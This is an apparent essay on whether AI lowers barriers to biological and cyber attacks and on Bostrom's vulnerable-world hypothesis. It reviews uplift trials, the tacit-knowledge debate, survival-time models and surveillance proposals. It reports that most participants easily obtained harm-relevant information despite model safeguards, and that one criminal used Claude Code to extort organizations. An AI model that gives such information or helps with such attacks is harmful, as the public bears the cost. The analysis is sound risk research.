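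In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. That result shows the model's knowledge, but a novice might not know what to ask it or how to recognize a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on difficult problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, all of which they could do at a desk. Some could use several leading AI models and others only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts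 working without AI on four of the task sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

AI clearly helped, but the comparison with experts may make the novices look better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten of the 57 participants came from backgrounds such as English and philosophy. They did the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and each typically did one coding task. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

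Two other results suggest that AI might eventually help even more. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of them. 89.6 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm, although developers had trained these models to withhold it.

Developers have found similar effects in their own tests. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic found notable gains in a trial about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In 2026, to test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorate-level training to plan how to carry out catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully workable. These biologists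 already had much of the knowledge and skill that novices lack, so moderate help could matter more for them, although there are far fewer such people than novices.

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can also operate some specialized software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on programs that biologists use for design. The agents could choose suitable programs and take the first steps in using them. The researchers conclude that this ability could reduce the expertise needed to misuse such programs, but call for further tests of whether the agents can design anything.

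### What happened in the laboratory

None of these tests includes laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran the largest published trial of whether language models help novices with that work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

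For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, the basics of using AI. They had to work out which materials to ask for. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

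Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. Participants with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

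This null result is limited by how few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they actually got, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It provides fairly good evidence against a tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025, but little against a twofold one.

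People with AI also showed signs of partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Those with AI also succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Yet their confidence that AI was helping them declined over the eight weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because videos can show careful hand technique.

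The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the steps into a complete process. In other ways, success may have been harder in the trial than it would be for a determined person, who could study at night, continue for more than eight weeks and practice using AI. Two-fifths of the participants with AI never gave it a photograph of their work.

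The novices could have failed because they were clumsy or because they followed bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out which. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and assemble them. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had chosen correctly but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that many had ordered the right pieces along with others, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked.

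Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for 12 out of 56. Hands-on skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, at least in this task. However, people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might have failed even if they had chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled the participants and cope better with badly worded questions. Better advice should help, but it would take another laboratory trial to show how much.

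Even a large effect on novices might change the overall danger by much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely an outbreak caused by people would be if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance. This is a judgment, but it fits the idea of separate barriers, since novices would still need materials, money and a reason to do it. Some of the risk also comes from accidents and from people who are not novices.

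### Whether hands-on skill still protects people

Some people take the poor laboratory results as evidence of a lasting safeguard. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, argues that getting instructions was never the hard part. Scientists have published methods for growing cells and assembling DNA for decades, and AI has only made them faster to find. Much of what an experienced biologist knows is tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words and comes from years of practice. If lacking this knowledge is what stops people from making biological weapons, a better chatbot won't change that.

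In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They also estimate that learning to follow a long procedure without mistakes and recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biological systems every year.

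The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But the later tasks were much harder than the specialists had expected, so experts can either overestimate or underestimate this barrier.

Jia and colleagues' numbers also raise a difficulty for their argument. If basic skills were nearly enough, hundreds of thousands of people would already be close to the threshold, and AI could add only a limited number more. Something else would then have to explain why no catastrophic attack has happened, such as a shortage of people who want to carry one out, difficulty in getting materials, or a greater need for expert judgment than they allow. If the explanation is expert judgment, then tacit knowledge still protects people.

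Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to make an explosive and killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011. They conclude that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on the need for tacit knowledge to stop attackers. The case shows that a motivated person can learn demanding practical work alone. It is weaker evidence about pandemics, because working with a living pathogen may call for different skills than making an explosive, and the bomb's damage fell far short of civilizational devastation.

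Machines might instead do the laboratory work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Using it takes less practical skill than working at a bench. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. For now, an attacker who relied on such a system would need less skill but would have to own an expensive laboratory or get permission to use somebody else's, and that laboratory's owner could check what people ask it to do.

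### Computer attacks

Computer attacks require no laboratory and almost no special materials. The main barriers are knowledge, skill, helpers and time, and AI can reduce the need for all four. Criminals had already lowered these barriers by selling ready-made attack software to people who couldn't write their own.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude Code programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demand money to keep it secret. Work on that scale would normally have taken a team. Another person used Claude to create ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This person seemed unable to write the difficult parts without AI. These cases are more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

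Such reports show what people can do with AI in practice, which a laboratory trial cannot. But they have no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have managed without AI, perhaps by buying the software from someone else. Anthropic could also describe only the criminals it caught.

Bostrom's threshold is also much higher than the harm done by serious crime. NotPetya, malicious software that the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, about one eight-thousandth of that year's world GDP. To meet Bostrom's economic standard, an attack would have to do several thousand times as much damage every year for more than a decade. An attack that kept power or water supplies down across many countries might conceivably start an economic collapse of that size, but evidence that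 less skilled people can now extort hospitals does little to show whether they could carry out such an attack.

### Whether defense gets cheaper too

A falling threshold would matter less if the same progress made protection easier, and there is a good case that it could for software. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use only those that he finds and the defender misses, on average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This number rises from 9 when *p* is 10 per cent to 25 at 50 per cent, then falls to about 1 at 99 per cent.

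Better tools for finding flaws would then help attackers at first and defenders later. AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this general pattern in 2019. The example assumes that defenders repair everything at once, but real defenders don't. A hospital may run old equipment that is hard to update, and a new version of a program brings new flaws. Even so, a company can send one repair to millions of computers in a day, and attackers can't stop it from working on most of them.

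Nobody can update human bodies so quickly, but AI is helping to design vaccines. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) reports that scientists at the University of Cambridge used AI to design a vaccine against many coronaviruses at once, to avoid having to keep chasing new variants. In its first human trial, the vaccine appeared safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. The team hopes to do the same for influenza and Ebola.

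Vaccinating people before an outbreak would be much more useful than responding quickly to one, since a pathogen does little harm to an immune population. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but more than a million people had already died. However, an early trial in healthy volunteers mainly tests safety and does not show that a vaccine prevents disease, and an attacker could choose a pathogen that no vaccine covers.

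Preparation might also discourage attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a report by RAND, an American research organization, that proposes nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including controlling access to dangerous information and to the materials for a weapon. RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Preparedness could deter even some members of the apocalyptic residual, who don't fear punishment but might not bother with an attack they expected to fail.

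Attack and defense often use the same tools, so it is hard to speed up only one. Axios notes that RAND wants to protect the same biological software and data that contribute to some of the most exciting medical advances. Controls that are too loose help attackers, but controls so tight that vaccine designers can't easily get what they need slow defense as well.

Defense and attack also differ in who has to pay. Nielsen points out that many kinds of safety are public goods, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. A vaccine that costs $10 per person would cost $82 billion to give to everyone in the world. If progress made it ten times cheaper, the bill would still be $8.2 billion, which only governments and a few very rich people could pay. If the same progress also made an attack ten times cheaper, cutting its cost from $1 million to $100,000, far more people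 could afford one.

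## Why the least careful actor decides the outcome

When an attack becomes cheap enough for more people to afford, the danger grows even if the newcomers are no more inclined to attack than those who could already afford it. Suppose that *N* actors could each devastate civilization, and that each has the same small chance *p* of doing so in any given year, whatever the others do. Each actor has a 1 − *p* chance of not doing so in a given year, so the chance that none of them does so in *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*).

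The median survival time is the number of years it takes for that chance to fall to one half. For small *p*, it is about 0.69 / (*N* × *p*). If *p* is one in a million, the median is about 690 years with a thousand actors and about 7 years with a hundred thousand.

| Number of actors | *p* = 1 in a million | *p* = 1 in 100 million | *p* = 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690 years | 69,000 years | 6.9 million years |
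| 100,000 | 7 years | 690 years | 69,000 years |
| 10 million | 25 days | 7 years | 690 years |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 44 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |

A median can make the danger look more distant than it is. With a median time to devastation of 690 years, the chance of devastation is 1 per cent within 10 years and 5 per cent within 51.

In the table everyone is equally careful, but real people differ. Suppose that 999 of a thousand actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the world, and the last has a chance of one in a hundred. The median time until destruction is then 69 years. Making the 999 perfectly safe would leave it at 69 years, while making the reckless one perfectly safe would raise it to about 690,000. When the chances are small, the total yearly risk is roughly the sum of everyone's chances, so one reckless actor can account for nearly all of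 it. If people differ less than this, the number of actors matters more than how reckless the worst of them is.

### Sotos's model of civilization lifetimes

Astronomers can use the same formula to estimate how long civilizations last, which affects how many people might hear from. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the formula to civilizations that their own members can destroy. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, estimates that Earth now has about two people able to do this, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of destroying civilization would have to be below about one in 2,900. If each had a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the median would be only 34 years, so having few such actors doesn't make a civilization safe.

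Sotos expects biotechnology to enormously increase the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. To estimate the increase, he searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million authors' names, of which some 180,000 appeared on at least five articles. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but his figure is a guess at how many could use a dangerous technique that nobody has yet discovered.

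He has no comparable data for *p*, so he tries different values. With 180,000 actors, a yearly chance of one in ten million gives a median of 39 years, and one in a billion gives about 3,900. His prediction that human civilization will probably last decades to centuries therefore depends mostly on his assumption about people's restraint. He imagines hospitals employing a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients, any of whom could end civilization. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would then require a *p* below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature makes impossible.

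The number of actors may also keep growing. Sotos calculates that growth of 1 per cent a year would cut a median of 600 years to about 190. By the same method, if the number doubled every ten years, a median of 690 years would shrink to 56.

He also suggests that his model could explain why nobody has found signs of other civilizations. After 80 times the median survival time, only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left, and the visible universe has roughly 10^24 stars. But the lack of signs is weak evidence for the model, because we would be just as unlikely to find any if intelligent life hardly ever arose.

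The results also depend on what counts as the end. Sotos built on a 2013 model by Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before its numbers fell below 4,000. But with ten billion people, those odds imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, so the world would meet Bostrom's standard of devastation on the first day or soon after. Humanity could last for thousands of years after that because a small population contains few attackers and has time to regrow between attacks.

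### Malicious, mistaken and careless people

Sotos's *p* covers every reason why someone might end civilization, including hatred, mental illness, folly and incompetence. It helps to distinguish malicious, careless and mistaken people, because what stops one kind may not stop another. Malicious people want the destruction. Careless people don't want it but fail to take proper precautions. Mistaken people may take every precaution and think hard about the common good, and still decide to do something disastrous. A background check designed to find malicious people would pass most of the others.

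Australia's rabbits show how much damage one mistaken person can do. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to the country, but almost nobody did. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) why such mistakes become more likely as more people are able to make them. In their model, each person wants to act only if the act would do more good than harm, but estimates its value with some random error. The act happens if even one person's estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions,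 where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the act is worth −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person goes ahead only if their error is above 1, and the chance of that is about 16 per cent. The chance that five people all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. With twenty people it is 97 per cent, even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards acting.

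The curse is weaker for acts that are obviously terrible. If the act is worth −3, the chance that one person goes ahead is only 0.13 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five does is 0.7 per cent. It would take about 500 people to raise that chance to 50 per cent. Hardly anyone could mistake destroying civilization for a good thing, but the curse is dangerous when people could easily misjudge whether a particular experiment would destroy it.

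People's errors may also be less independent than the model requires. Scientists read the same journals and can all be misled by the same wrong result. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead would fall from 58 to 41 per cent. If they shared the whole error, the chance would be 16 per cent however many people there were, because they would either all go ahead or all hold back.

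Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgment suggests. They can share their evidence, or each can estimate the act's value on the assumption that everybody else has decided against it. In one version of the model, the best rule for four people is to act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. For the act worth −1, this would cut the chance that somebody goes ahead from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If just one of the four ignored the rule, the chance would be 21 per cent, so the rule's benefit depends partly on the person least willing to follow it.

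*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their rule of holding back. People who act against the majority have often been right, and the rule would have stopped them too. This is a strong objection to applying the rule everywhere, but a weaker one where a mistake could devastate civilization, because the benefits of a hundred good decisions might not make up for it.

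### Why halving the apocalyptic residual helps so little

Better information might correct mistaken people, and better training might help careless ones, but neither would stop people who want to destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this "apocalyptic residual", which would be over 8,200 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which mass destruction becomes too easy, by only 5 or 10 per cent.

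Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive the next such technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that each attacker could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to kill 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, would then be 1,200, 120, 12, two or one respectively.

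Now suppose that 1,000 people would attack, and that some program reduces them to 500. If devastating civilization takes 1,200 attackers, 1,000 were already too few. If it takes 120 or fewer, 500 are still enough. The program therefore makes no difference in any of the five cases. It would matter only if the number required were between 500 and 1,000.

The general calculation uses logarithms because the possibilities are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so a halving covers that fraction of an order of magnitude. If the number of attackers required is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of five orders of magnitude, the chance that it lies between the original figure and half of it is 0.3 / 5, or 6 per cent. The chance would be 10 per cent for a range of three orders and 5 per cent for a range of six.

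This is an average over very different cases, because we don't know which of them is real. Where one attacker is enough and attackers are rare, halving their number reduces the risk by a much larger proportion. If 0.01 attacks are expected over some period, the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If ten are expected, it falls only from 99.995 per cent to 99.3 per cent. Reducing the residual is therefore most useful while few people have the means to act.

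The survival formula gives a similar result when *p* is uncertain. Suppose there are 100,000 actors over a century, and *p* is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million, one in ten million, one in 100 million or one in a billion. The chance of devastation, averaged over these five values, is 55 per cent. Halving the number of actors reduces it by about a tenth, to 49 per cent.

In the same example, civilization has a 45 per cent chance of surviving the century, because in the two safest cases it would almost certainly survive. Putting the average of the five values of *p*, about 2.2 in a million, into the formula wrongly gives one chance in 4.5 billion. Sotos writes that allowing *p* to vary around its average makes survival less likely. He is right about known differences between people, although the effect is tiny when each person's *p* is small. But uncertainty about how dangerous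 people are in general makes survival more likely, often by a great deal. A confident prediction of doom therefore needs good evidence that *p* is high, as well as a large number of actors.

### Whether capable people are less dangerous

In the formula, newcomers have the same *p* as people who could already attack, but they could easily be more dangerous. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that ability and the motive to kill may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably highly educated, disciplined and well employed, and has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by guiding the loner through work that now requires a trained virologist.

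Suppose 100,000 experts are able to destroy the world, and each has a one in 100 million chance of attacking in any year. The median time until the first attack is then about 690 years. If 900,000 more people gain the ability and are just as unlikely to use it, the median falls to 69 years. If the newcomers are ten times as likely to attack as the experts, it falls to less than 8 years.

The evidence for the correlation is thin. Amodei names skilled people who did kill, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who avoided capture for nearly twenty years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. He also admits that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. He replies that only able people succeed at difficult attacks, so the successful attackers will be able even if most people who want to kill are not. This reply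 is sound, but it also means that we can't tell from a list of successful attackers whether he is right. Crimes that take little skill, such as the school shootings he points to, are a better test.

Amodei says the best objection to his view is that some of the loners might never use their new ability. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of patient work, even with an AI's guidance. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he considers these obstacles flimsy protection, because the motive for an attack "only has to materialize once" and people's motives can change.

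The probability *p* is the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Amodei writes that in mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial with novices did not show this for a whole attack, but if it held, a median of 690 years would fall to between 230 and 345. If it also turned out that only one in ten of those with the motive had the patience to try, the median would rise to between 2,300 and 3,450 years.

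### Attackers who copy one another

Attackers also influence each other, so their actions aren't independent. Amodei observes that violent people seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied better-known ones, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. He knows of no technological change that would explain the shift.

For a given number of attackers, copying delays the devastation of civilization if one attacker is enough to cause it, but can hasten it if several are needed. Suppose one is enough, and one appears every ten years on average. If attackers act independently, the median time to devastation is 7 years. If they copy one another and the same number arrive in groups of ten, there is only one group per century on average, and the median rises to 69 years. The other nine attackers in each group make no difference,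 because the first has already devastated civilization.

Suppose that devastation takes 300 attackers within a year, each destroying one city, and that an average of ten appear every year. If they act independently, the world loses about ten cities a year, but there is almost no chance of 300 attackers in the same year. If they copy one another, a wave that brought thirty years' worth of attackers at once would be enough. Copying is therefore part of the danger in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where the first destroyed city would give many other people the idea.

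An attack might also need several people working together, and Ćirković thinks even a Type-1 vulnerability probably requires some minimum number of them. If a plotter needed five helpers, and each had an even chance of refusing or going to the police, only one plot in 32 would get past that stage. The median time would be 32 times as long, as long as plotters still needed helpers.

### Delay and escape

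Most of these corrections usefully multiply the median by some number, but under the formula any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually destroys civilization. The same is true of a constant risk from asteroids, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The important questions are how long destruction takes and whether the risk stays constant.

Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent, which makes the median time until it happens 69 years. Cutting the risk once to 0.1 per cent raises the median to about 690 years, but the chance of surviving still shrinks towards zero over time. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and falls steadily, halving every twenty years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 75 per cent, because the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

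The rarity of people who want a global catastrophe mostly delays one. Many violent people have a political aim that the end of civilization would defeat, and those who want catastrophe for its own sake may be too few or too disorganized to achieve much. If this makes *p* a hundred times smaller, the median time to catastrophe becomes a hundred times longer, but a hundredfold increase in the number of people able to cause one would cancel the gain. If everyone on Earth had the means, a median of 1,000 years would require no more than one catastrophic act in about 12 trillion person-years. The same rarity could protect civilization for longer than anyone can usefully plan if only a few thousand people ever have the means.

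Policy can also raise or lower *p*. Ćirković warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance and policing gradually turn into totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so creates a reason for still more surveillance. A program that caught half of all plotters but doubled their number would leave as many at large as before. He hopes that deradicalization could shrink the residual instead, though he expects it to gain time rather than reduce the residual to zero.

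A complete defense would end a vulnerability by reducing the number of empowered actors to zero. Sotos doubts that the safety would last. He imagines a million possible biological attacks, each taking a year to counter. If people discovered them one after another, civilization would be exposed for a million years, even though every defense worked. His example depends on each attack needing its own defense. If every defense still took a year but stopped a thousand kinds of attack, as clean indoor air might do for many airborne diseases, the exposure would last about a thousand years.

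## What would protect a vulnerable world, and at what cost

If every new attack needs its own defense, people can prepare only for the attacks they have thought of. Bostrom therefore asks what would protect civilization against black balls in general, including those nobody foresees. He considers four ways to stabilize the world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals closely enough to stop any attack in preparation, and governing the world well enough to restrain states. He thinks that the first two can help in particular cases, but that general protection would take both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

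### Why restricting technology and changing motives fall short

Bostrom rules out halting all invention, but he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. Such a ban protects people only against dangers that somebody has recognized, and only until somebody makes the same discovery another way. Secrecy has the same weakness and can also backfire. When scientists argued over whether to publish certain experiments on bird flu, the controversy drew more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

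Researchers often defend risky work by saying that somebody else will do it if they don't. Bostrom replies that funding a scientist's work would be a waste of money if it made no difference to when a discovery happened. If the work does bring the discovery forward, then stopping it delays the danger, and even a month's delay could matter when a defense is on its way.

How much changing people's motives would help depends on the type of vulnerability. If a single attacker could destroy civilization, a program to change motives would have to reduce the apocalyptic residual to zero. The prospects are better for Type-2a vulnerabilities, such as the safe first strike, because they may involve only a few governments. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear. Type-2b vulnerabilities, such as worse global warming, involve billions of people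 who each gain a little from doing harm. People might now be willing to forgo a saving of up to 1 per cent of their income to avoid doing harm. Raising that limit to 2 per cent would avert disaster only if the harmful action saved them between 1 and 2 per cent.

### Which dangers policing and global governance cover

Preventive policing is the main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. Since punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual, the police would have to catch people before they acted. Whether they could do so depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations are visible and distinguishable from innocent activity. A year's work in a laboratory might be easy to spot, but in the "easy nukes" scenario, a bomber with a pane of glass and a battery could look like someone repairing a window.

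Policing does little to prevent a safe first strike, because a government with perfect control over its own people can still attack another country. Bostrom suspects that states' control over their people may have made past wars worse, since modern states used it to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. This kind of danger calls for global governance. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to check or keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

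Global governance is also the main remedy for worse global warming, because it could compel every country to cut emissions. Constant surveillance would be unnecessary. Emissions build up slowly, so governments could punish polluters afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped.

Some dangers call for both remedies. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone else exposed, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

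He claims that the two remedies together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. A Type-0 disaster, in which responsible people wrongly believe that an experiment is safe, could still happen if the regulators shared the mistake. The world authority would not have to be democratic or even international. If the only aim is to prevent devastation, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Some people in the late 1940s were ready to seek that outcome through preventive war against the Soviet Union.

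### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag constantly uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. If the programs detect something suspicious, they send the recording to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names as a reminder of how people could misuse such a system.

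Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, which was about $88 trillion. If GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, the share falls to about 0.8 per cent, so his claim holds on that measure. The system would cost less than the world spends on its armed forces. Bostrom expects it might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

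The $140 is an assumption about future prices, however, and the real cost would depend heavily on false alarms. If an officer needs ten minutes to review an alarm and works 1,800 hours a year, one false alarm a year from each of today's 8.2 billion people would require about 760,000 officers. One a day from each person would require about 280 million, and the entire budget would come to roughly $4,100 per officer, with nothing left for equipment.

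The officers might also have to know what an attack looks like, which could mean teaching them how to carry one out. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, as Bostrom finds plausible, a random group of 760,000 people has a slightly better than even chance of including at least one such person. Screening would lower that chance but not eliminate it.

False alarms matter even more if they lead to prison. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters in the world, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners. A test that caught every plotter would stay within that limit only if it wrongly flagged no more than one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, 82 million innocent people would go to prison.

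### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to put such measures in place if we waited for a black ball to appear. A leading laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The authorities could have days or hours to respond, while the Panopticon would take years to build.

International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges a more encouraging case, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But even when everyone agrees about a danger, one reluctant country can hold up a treaty for years,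 and it would be even harder to negotiate about a secret danger.

He therefore suggests that governments could build the capacity for intensive surveillance in advance and leave most of it switched off. This would help if the attack resembled something the system could already recognize, but much less if it were a complete surprise, because programmers would first have to learn what the preparations looked like and then program the system to distinguish them from ordinary life. If they had only hours, they might fail even if everyone wore a camera.

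### What Bostrom concludes and what readers took from it

Bostrom concludes that his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in favor but that other reasons may outweigh. The more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger this reason becomes, in rough proportion. He says he has not settled whether these changes would be desirable overall. The reason also covers only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and to solve the gravest international problems, and does not support censoring unpopular opinions or running the world's affairs in general.

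Many readers have thought Bostrom recommends much more. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok wrote as if Bostrom thought that even a small credence in the hypothesis required constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. When a commenter objected that Bostrom never claims this, Tabarrok conceded that his language had been sloppy. But he maintained that Bostrom recommends surveillance if preventing catastrophe is all that matters. He cited the summary of policy implications that opens Bostrom's paper, where Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with cheap weapons of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

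Other critics blame the presentation. Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, but they complain that his TED talk and an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris centered on "turnkey totalitarianism", a surveillance system ready to be switched on. They also object to the end of a popular article, where he told anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilize civilization. The article went no further than the paper in substance, since the paper contains nearly the same sentence. But a reader of the paper has also read pages of qualifications, while a listener may remember only the Panopticon.

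Ćirković opposes the Panopticon but defends Bostrom on this point. He thinks Bostrom very clearly proposes measures only in proportion to the threat, so total surveillance would be justified only if humanity turned out to be very unlucky.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

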